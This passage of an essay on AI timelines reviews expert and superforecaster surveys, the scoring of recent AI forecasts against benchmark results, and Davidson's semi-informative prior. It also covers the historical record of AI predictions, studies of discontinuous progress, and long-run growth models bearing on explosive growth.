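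Metaculus, where anyone can join and revise a forecast at any time, gives a more continuous record. Hadshar reports that its forecasters' median date for strong AGI was 2040 in October 2022. That year, one tournament team noted that the site's AGI date had just dropped by 15 years within months. The median moved later during 2025, to late 2033, but the expected wait at the end of that year was about eight years, down from about 17 in October 2022. Swings of that size suggest that the median closely follows the latest AI models, so its value in any one month deserves little weight.

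### What economists expect AI to do to growth

Karger and his co-authors wanted to separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what capable AI will do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. They had written to 4,866 experts, and about 3 per cent finished it. Only two of the economists were on the team's list of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates.

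Everyone forecast US GDP growth based on their own view of AI, and then under each of the three scenarios. The table gives each group's median forecast of average annual growth, in per cent, if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid.

| Group | 2025–29: slow | moderate | rapid | 2045–49: slow | moderate | rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
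| AI specialists | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Based on their own views of AI, all four groups expected growth of 2.4 or 2.5 per cent for 2025–29, about the recent rate. They expected this even though they did not think AI would stall. The average economist gave the moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance and the rapid one 14 per cent. Most official and private forecasters expected lower growth than the economists did, at about 2 per cent.

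In the rapid-progress scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, yet the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent around 2047, below the American average from 1951 to 1973. The economists' 80 per cent range ran from 1 to 7 per cent. The median forecast in every group was far below the 30 per cent a year that some growth modellers call explosive. The economists' written reasons were mostly that new technologies take decades to spread and raise productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

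Karger and colleagues then divided the spread in the economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2025–29, about 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario made up 16 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario would occur made up only 0.3 per cent. They conclude that economists disagree much more about the effects of powerful AI than about whether it is coming. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite.

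The 0.3 per cent is less informative than it looks, because if nobody in the sample thinks rapid progress would raise growth by much more than a percentage point, disagreement about its likelihood cannot change the growth forecast much. A sample with more people who expect explosive growth could give a different answer. Karger and colleagues also note that people may interpret the same scenario differently, and that the survey page showed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

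A shorter version of the survey, which LEAP members answered in February 2026, gives the conclusion better support. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, double the figure in the main study. The economists' growth forecasts were nearly the same as in the main study, at 2.5 per cent overall for 2025–29 and 3.0 per cent if progress was rapid. The samples differ, but it seems that economists can become much more optimistic about AI without changing their view of the economy.

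### Scoring the recent forecasts

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a LEAP panellist, compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He included his own forecasts, which mostly predicted faster progress than the panel's and were often still too slow. In the table, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult benchmarks in mathematics and programming. The 80 per cent time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled human would need.

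| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80 per cent time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
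| Share of work tasks assisted by AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The time-horizon forecast went out of date fastest. LEAP surveyed its panel from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

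Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He says it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, also did well. Progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described, and it forecast annualised revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure of about $65 billion.

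His verdict on company leaders seems too generous, because it depends on which of their statements one counts. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought AI was increasingly likely to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In May 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. That period has not ended, but unemployment has come nowhere near that level so far. The leaders' forecasts of AI's abilities have been much more accurate than their forecasts of its economic effects.

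The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem or something similar by December 2027. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of substantially helping to solve one by 2040, and the most sceptical quarter gave 30 per cent or less. OpenAI's proof came in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had expected such results. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

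Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread scores that rise along a steady curve. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a test has doubled its score, so the equivalent step from 10 per cent is to 20, not 12. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes, around the end of 2025.

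Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This gives little reason to trust people with slow timelines more, because many with fast timelines expected the same.

### From short-run scores to long-run dates

In the tournament data, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The result concerns risk, not dates, and many of the settled questions had nothing to do with AI. Still, it is a reason not to adopt the long-run views of whoever has scored best so far.

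The AI misses are also not fully independent. Superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred on all three benchmarks and on the Olympiad, but these were nearly the same mistake, an underestimate of how fast language models would improve. The forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, so correcting their current dates by the full size of their old errors would be wrong. They may still be underestimating progress, as LEAP's forecasters did with the time horizon even after a year of surprises.

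Whether these errors carry over to forecasts of economic change depends on what slows that change. If firms need a fixed number of years to put a new capability to use, a capability that arrives three years early brings its economic effects forward by three years. That is a large shift if the delay is five years, but a small one if it is forty. AI revenue and use at work have both exceeded the forecasts, though by less than benchmark scores did. Both are still small relative to the whole economy. $100 billion a year is about a third of one per cent of American GDP, so AI revenue could double and still barely show up in the growth figures.

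In climate technology, forecasters were much too optimistic about hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines, which have to be built and paid for. Robots and factories may turn out to be more like these than like mathematics benchmarks. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are a reason to doubt that forecasters generally expect technology to arrive later than it does.

Even if the economists became certain of rapid AI progress, their own answers imply that their median forecast for growth around 2047 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent. They disagree with people who expect explosive growth about what happens after AI becomes better than people at most work, and no benchmark result so far bears on that. The first of their growth forecasts, for 2025–29, can be checked in 2030.

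## Base rates from the history of technology

Some people argue for late dates without looking closely at AI. They say that inventors and their backers usually promise new technologies sooner than they arrive, and that technologies that transform the world are rare, so anyone who hears that one is about to arrive should expect a long wait. Turning this outside view into a probability requires choosing which past cases to count.

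The claim about broken promises is easy to illustrate but hard to test. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes an attempt to score old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, which yielded very little. Many of the forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear which machines would count. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and there was seldom a simple baseline, such as extending the trend, to compare their forecasts with. The Forecasting Research Institute did score its tournament, but the errors there ran in both directions. Announced technologies may well generally come late, but there is little good evidence for it. The claim about rarity is easier to quantify.

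### From a run of failures to a probability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He derived his answer, the rule of succession, by treating each day as a trial with the same unknown chance p of success and assuming that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start.

For an invention, each year of work is a trial, and the trial succeeds in the year when the invention arrives. If the yearly chance is p, then n failures in a row have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures each possible p therefore gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of success next year is the average of p under those weights. With both integrals running from 0 to 1:

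∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a study for Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. The field of AI dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, and the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of 16 more failures in a row is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 65/81, or about 80 per cent. The chance of AGI by 2036 would then be about 20 per cent.

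Davidson thinks this estimate is much too high. In 1956, Laplace's rule would have given researchers a 50 per cent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of each trial. If trials are months instead of years, the ten-year figure is 99 per cent. Laplace's starting point suits someone who knows nothing about the question, but people in 1956 knew that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year.

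### Davidson's semi-informative prior

Davidson keeps the method but sets the chance of success in the first year at a low figure, 1/N, which he takes from historical cases. One can picture Laplace's rule as starting with two imaginary trials, a success and a failure. Davidson's prior starts with one imaginary success and N − 1 imaginary failures. After n real failures the tally is one success in N + n trials, so the chance next year is 1/(N + n). The chance of no success in the next k years is a product that collapses as before:

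(N + n − 1)/(N + n) × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) × … × (N + n + k − 2)/(N + n + k − 1) = (N + n − 1)/(N + n + k − 1)

His central value for N is 300. By the end of 2026 the field has gone 70 years without AGI, so the chance of continued failure over the ten years to the end of 2036 is 369/379, which leaves a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI. That chance is 5.6 per cent with N = 100 and 0.9 per cent with N = 1,000. Laplace's rule, which is the case N = 2, gives 12 per cent.

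A person who holds this prior gives even odds to success within the first N − 1 years. With N = 300, the chance of AGI arriving by now was only 19 per cent, so its absence is unsurprising and barely changes the forecast. After seventy years without success, the chance for the next year falls from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Davidson concludes that the argument "we have been trying for ages and failing" is much weaker than it sounds. By itself, that argument can bring a high estimate down to about 5 per cent by 2036. Anybody who went much lower in 2021 must have believed that, even before research began, AGI was likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

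He also considers a prior for people who would learn faster from failure. It starts with half an imaginary success and proportionately fewer imaginary failures, so each real failure counts double and the chance next year becomes 1/(N + 2n). For N = 300, this lowers his estimate for 2036 only slightly, from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year in which a few dozen people work on AI is a poorer trial than a year in which many thousands do. Davidson therefore also counts trials by the growth of total research effort, where each 1 per cent rise in all the researcher-years so far is one trial. He converts these trials to ordinary years using the 4.3 per cent a year at which American research grew between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, so each calendar year of AI research counted as about two and a half ordinary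 years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as roughly 159 ordinary years without success, with about 40 more to come by 2036. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by then is 40/498, or 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when counting calendar years. The same adjustment raises the forecast for 2026 to 2036 from 2.6 to about 5 per cent.

His other measure of effort is the computing power behind the largest AI system so far. To use it, he has to decide how much computing power is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI found that the computing needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort doubled roughly once in that time, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. Computing power was growing so fast that this measure gives a great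 many trials before 2036, even on his cautious assumption that the largest system in 2036 would cost $100 million to train. About two years after he made that assumption, in 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

The table gives Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036. The low, central and high columns use first-year chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300 and 1 in 100. The high columns also assume faster growth in effort.

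| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column assumes that researchers had no real chance until about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. On that assumption, the failures of the 1960s are almost no evidence about the chance of success in the 2030s.

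For his headline figure, Davidson gives each way of counting a weight of 30 per cent and puts the remaining 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. He then shifts the weights towards the versions that gave the highest probability to the failure up to 2020. The result is an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 per cent. He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6 per cent.

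### Where the first-year chance comes from

Nearly everything depends on N, which Davidson estimates from four classes of past cases, all of which he considers weak evidence. The class he trusts most consists of ambitious goals that a serious scientific field has tried to reach. He lists 11 successes in areas such as medicine, transport and energy, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he assumes that such a field has a 25 per cent chance of reaching its goal in a century, which corresponds to N = 300. Without this correction he might have chosen N = 50.

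As a check, he looked at what scientists were trying to build in 2020. If that included ten transformative technologies, each with a first-year chance of success well above 1 in 100, we should expect a revolution about every decade. He expects fewer than one every two decades, so he keeps the chance below 1 in 100.

People with slow timelines usually take inventions that transform work and society as their reference class. Davidson assumes two such changes so far, presumably the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If every year since farming began counted equally, two events in some 12,000 years would make the yearly chance about 1 in 6,000. He instead assumes that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which concentrates it in recent times. This gives him an upper limit for AGI of 1 in 130 per year. His choice of how to count years raises the estimate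 more than fortyfold, and two events are too few to check which choice is better.

Mathematics has the best data of the four classes. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved notable conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson thought this class the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, but it has since become the most instructive. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, and suggested that its age was a sign it would not be solved soon. With a first-year chance of 1 in 170 and 166 failed years since 1859, Davidson's formula gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a solution in 2026. The hypothesis was solved that November. The base rate described human mathematicians working much as they had since the nineteenth century,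 and it stopped applying when AI began to do mathematics, a change that nobody could have predicted by counting failed years.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

Another reference class is earlier predictions of AI itself. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be improving their own designs by 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

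Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and found that the field was less uniformly reckless than these quotations suggest. Simon added that people would keep an economic advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. The most extreme prediction, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 *Life* article that attributed it to Minsky, who denied having said it. In a survey of 67 computer scientists published in 1973, only 27 per cent expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares that survey with recent ones and concludes that researchers then were not much more optimistic than researchers today.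 Muehlhauser also found that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow jobs, such as configuring computer orders. The history therefore contains one clear wave of overoptimism about human-level AI, in a small field, and calling it a repeating cycle is a stretch.

Armstrong and Sotala tried to study the record more systematically, using a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39 per cent). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala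 also tested the joking claim that experts predict AI just in time to save their own lives, but only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

They concluded that experts had no special skill at predicting when AI will arrive and that everyone should widen their uncertainty, which seems fair. But the 15 failures don't show that AI forecasts run early. Until a technology arrives, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, even if the technology arrives the next year. The forecasts that had failed by 2012 were also bound to include many short-range ones, because the long-range ones had not come due.

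AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates, survey medians and repeated predictions by the same person from the original collection, reducing it from 95 entries to 65. Six predictions from before 1980 gave unusually early dates, but after that people tended to name dates about equally far ahead, whatever the year. People who volunteered public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the predictions in a collection of this kind came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Dozens of mistaken forecasts are much weaker evidence when the people who made them talked to each other.

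### How often progress jumps

People with slow timelines also point out that current AI falls well short of AGI, so an early arrival would need a leap, and leaps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) is the most careful attempt to count them. The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and compared each new record with the trend before it. They measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

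They found ten events that caused large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one. On average a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. This is a loose upper limit, because they had chosen trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when a neural network called AlexNet won the main contest in 2012. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a rougher approach. It lists 50 technologies and counts 12 as big discontinuities, though its author allows that a stricter judge might confirm only a third of those, or 8 per cent of the list.

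*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events, which include an Egyptian pyramid, an unusually large steamship, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the atomic bomb. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold per unit of weight in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 2,000 times better than the best of them. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was a different kind of jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to cross, and the first that could was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this jump, though not from crossing times alone. AI could produce jumps of this second kind, for example if a system improves steadily but is useless for a whole job until it can do the last few tasks in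 it.

The rarity of jumps supports late dates only if the existing trend is slow. A steep trend can reach a distant level in a few years without a jump, so people have to measure how steep the trends in AI are.

### The choice of class

With the same 64 years of failure, Davidson could have reported a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 using Laplace's rule, 4 per cent using N = 300, or 1.5 per cent using N = 1,000. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year since then counts equally, the chance is 0.2 per cent. Davidson has a good objection to this last estimate, since a year in ancient Egypt saw very little technological progress. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the period before 1956 amounts to 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate for N = 300 is about 3 per cent. He has no equally good way to choose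 among the more plausible values of N.

Counts of jumps have the same weakness. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. The giant steamship was 400 years ahead of its time if ships are assumed to grow at a steady rate, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the forecast includes the already accelerating growth of warships.

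A more basic objection is that the model describes nothing real. A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's model, argues that no clear-cut "first trial" of AGI ever took place, let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the approach useless. Davidson accepts that research is not a series of independent draws. He also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the yearly chances of AGI were within a factor of two of the simple model's. But those versions assume no knowledge of how many steps remain, so their agreement with the simple model is irrelevant to people who think they can tell how close AI is and so have information that his model leaves out.

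He left it out on purpose, because he was asking what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Treating the answer as a finished forecast would be a mistake, and some critics think the people around him made mistakes of this sort. The online post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of having had bad AI timelines and letting them control its funding. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls thinking that several future leaders of AI safety research were making a pretty bad bet when they staked their careers on the technology.

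### How fast a low prior gives way

The prior with N = 300 gives AGI a 2.6 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036, or odds of 10 to 369. A person with this prior might also have thought, as Todd did, that AI had a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem or something similar by the end of 2027. OpenAI's system then solved one in September 2026. To update, the person has to judge how likely that was if AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 and how likely it was if AGI will not.

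Suppose the chance of the proof was 50 per cent if AGI is coming. For the overall chance to have been 7 per cent, it must have been about 6 per cent if AGI is not coming. The proof was therefore about 8.5 times as likely if AGI is coming as if it is not. This raises the odds that AGI is coming from 10:369 to 85:369, and the probability from 2.6 to about 19 per cent, so one event offsets most of the effect of a 300-year prior. The same multiplier raises the prior with N = 100 from 5.6 per cent to about a third, and the prior with N = 1,000 from 0.9 to 7 per cent.

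Similarly, the failed AI predictions of the 1960s are weak evidence for later dates. Simon and Minsky had almost nothing to measure, and their errors are good evidence that hunches about distant machines are unreliable, but they are little help in deciding what to conclude from a machine that already does research mathematics. In 2021, Davidson listed conducting scientific research among the things AI was nowhere near doing.

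The Riemann hypothesis was proved two months later, but the person should not multiply by 8.5 again. That would raise the probability to 66 per cent by counting nearly the same fact twice. Once an AI system has solved one famous problem, a second solution soon afterwards is likely whether or not AGI is near. If the second proof is only 1.5 times as likely with AGI on the way as without it, the probability rises from 19 to about 26 per cent. The person should also count evidence against AGI arriving soon, such as the lack of any visible effect of AI on employment. If that is two-thirds as likely with AGI coming by 2036 as without it, the probability falls back to 19 per cent.

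The 50 per cent is also a guess, and people who think mathematics is a special case will choose a lower number. If the proof was only twice as likely with AGI on the way as without it, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to only 5 per cent. The estimate depends on the combined multiplier for everything AI has done so far, after allowing for overlap. Starting from N = 300, a probability below 5 per cent implies a multiplier below 2, and a probability above 50 per cent implies a multiplier above 37.

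## The long record of economic growth

If AI transforms the world, it should eventually change how fast the economy grows, so the history of growth is another possible source of a base rate. People who expect transformative AI sooner and people who expect it later both cite this history, but they start it at different dates.

The case for expecting slow growth relies on the record since about 1870. Output per person in the United States, the usual stand-in for the richest economies, has grown by about 2 per cent a year since then. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time without visibly changing the rate. If AI has a similar effect, Americans in 2050 will be about 60 per cent richer than they are now.

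The case for explosive growth starts with the record since around 10,000 BC. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) notes that the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Extending that pattern gives explosive growth of 30 per cent a year within decades, which would double the economy about every two and a half years. AI researcher Paul Christiano's short post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 1: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and doublings since then have taken 20 years or more.

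### Why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up

One explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. Before modern times, more output meant more food, so the population grew, and more people had more ideas. Ideas are unusual among the things that raise output, because any number of people can use the same one at once. In an example from Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by four units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

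The simplest equation for this kind of growth is

g = s × y^B

where y is world output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. In an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman puts B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the next doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many of them would fit into the 41 years after 2019. Roodman takes this infinity as a sign that the equation stops applying at some point, though output could become enormous first.

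The loop broke in rich countries around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they became richer. More output then raised incomes but no longer increased the population. Growth has been roughly steady since, and Davidson gives about 75 per cent probability to the explanation that a rising number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This explanation does not imply that 2 per cent growth will continue forever. The United Nations expects population growth to slow a great deal this century, and if the number of researchers also grows more slowly, income growth should fall.

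Michael Kremer found some evidence for the loop between population and technology in 1993. He compared five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population, which would happen by chance one time in 120. Larger regions probably had other advantages too, such as more species to farm, so the match is suggestive at best.

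### Extending the curve

Roodman added random shocks to the equation, since history includes plagues and wars, and fitted it to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His estimate for 10,000 BC is $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year. When he simulated 10,000 paths from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Davidson reports that, in the same model, the median date for the first year of 30 per cent growth is 2043.

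These dates are earlier than the simple calculation's 2060 because the fitted curve has the world economy already growing at about 7 per cent a year, twice the true rate. Davidson's version, which starts from the actual growth of the previous 20 years, delays explosive growth by about 40 years, into the 2080s. Roodman himself found that the model fits poorly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of his simulated paths. Growth also exceeded the model's predictions up to 1870 and 1913, and it has fallen below them at all four data points since 1990.

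The date of an older forecast of this kind has just passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population since the birth of Jesus and predicted, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked only eight years later and had halved by 2020.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, models growth as a series of steps instead of Roodman's single curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, divides two million years of output into three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output rose by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each period's growth was about a hundred times faster than the last. If that pattern holds, a new mode could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in a matter of days.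 His *Testing My Growth Model* gives a less extreme forecast, in which the shift takes under five years and leads to an economy that doubles every month or faster. Hanson says the data only "weakly" suggest this, which is fair because they contain only two transitions. Roodman notes that the next step after that could arrive within days and bring doublings every few seconds, so the step model eventually gives absurd results, as the curve does.

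### How good the ancient numbers are

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) checked the sources for early growth and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an earlier trend, and he thinks a one-off change fits the data at least as well.

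Christiano replied that the population estimate for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to erase the apparent speed-up between ancient and medieval times. He thinks that losing those data mostly returns people to their earlier views. He still prefers continuous acceleration, because growth clearly kept speeding up for centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and because a single curve has fewer adjustable parameters than three steps. Roodman replied that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate rises in strict proportion to output (B = 1), although any B above zero implies infinite output in a finite time. He accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and that all of them may be over.

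Garfinkel's criticism applies most strongly to the dates 2043 and 2047, which are unreliable because they come from fitting a curve to numbers that are partly guesses. It is a weaker objection to the general idea that growth can speed up again, because someone who thinks growth rose in steps still has to explain why there won't be another.

### Workers that a factory can build

AI could restart the loop by taking the place of the missing people. If AI systems and robots could do any job more cheaply than a person, extra output could again be spent on more workers, who would have more ideas. In Davidson's theory, the past 140 years are therefore an interruption that AI could end. The theory gives no date for this because the date depends on when such AI arrives.

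Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out under what conditions the loop would speed up. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in all physical inputs, including AI workers, raises output by β per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually improves technology by r per cent. An economy that grows by 1 per cent and reinvests in proportion then gets back β + r per cent, so growth accelerates if β + r is more than 1. Economists' best estimate of r for the United States is about 0.32, so β has to exceed 0.68. Copying every factory and worker should double output, which would make β equal to 1, unless land, energy or something else that people cannot copy runs short.

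They also consider a world in which technology stands still. At 2023 prices, enough computing to match a human brain, on a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, cost about $15,000 per AI worker. If the economy reinvested a fifth of its income, an ordinary share for a Western country, it would grow by 30 per cent a year. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything. However, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

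Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth at more than one in three if AI can replace human workers, and in an appendix he gives about 30 per cent for explosive growth by 2100 overall. Erdil and Besiroglu quote the 30 per cent as if it assumed that advanced AI arrives. Their own estimate is about 50 per cent this century, given AGI this century. They examine nine objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for human service, and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. These judgments are compatible with their 50 per cent estimate, since nine independent obstacles that each had a 7 per cent chance of preventing explosive growth would together prevent it about half the time.

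Their main precedent for regulation is Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. To estimate the chance of unknown obstacles, they use a method related to Laplace's rule. The growth rate has risen about thirtyfold since farming began, and one obstacle, falling birth rates, has appeared in that time. From this record, the method gives about a 40 per cent chance of another obstacle before the growth rate rises tenfold again. They think the true chance is much lower, partly because sunlight and land would allow output to grow at least a hundredfold even without improvements in efficiency.

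Someone can accept all this and still have a slow timeline. Erdil does, since he expects full automation of remote work only around 2045.

### When a tenth of the work cannot be sped up

Economists most often object that a few tasks whose productivity is hard to raise could hold back everything else. They call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that sectors where productivity stagnates take up a growing share of spending.

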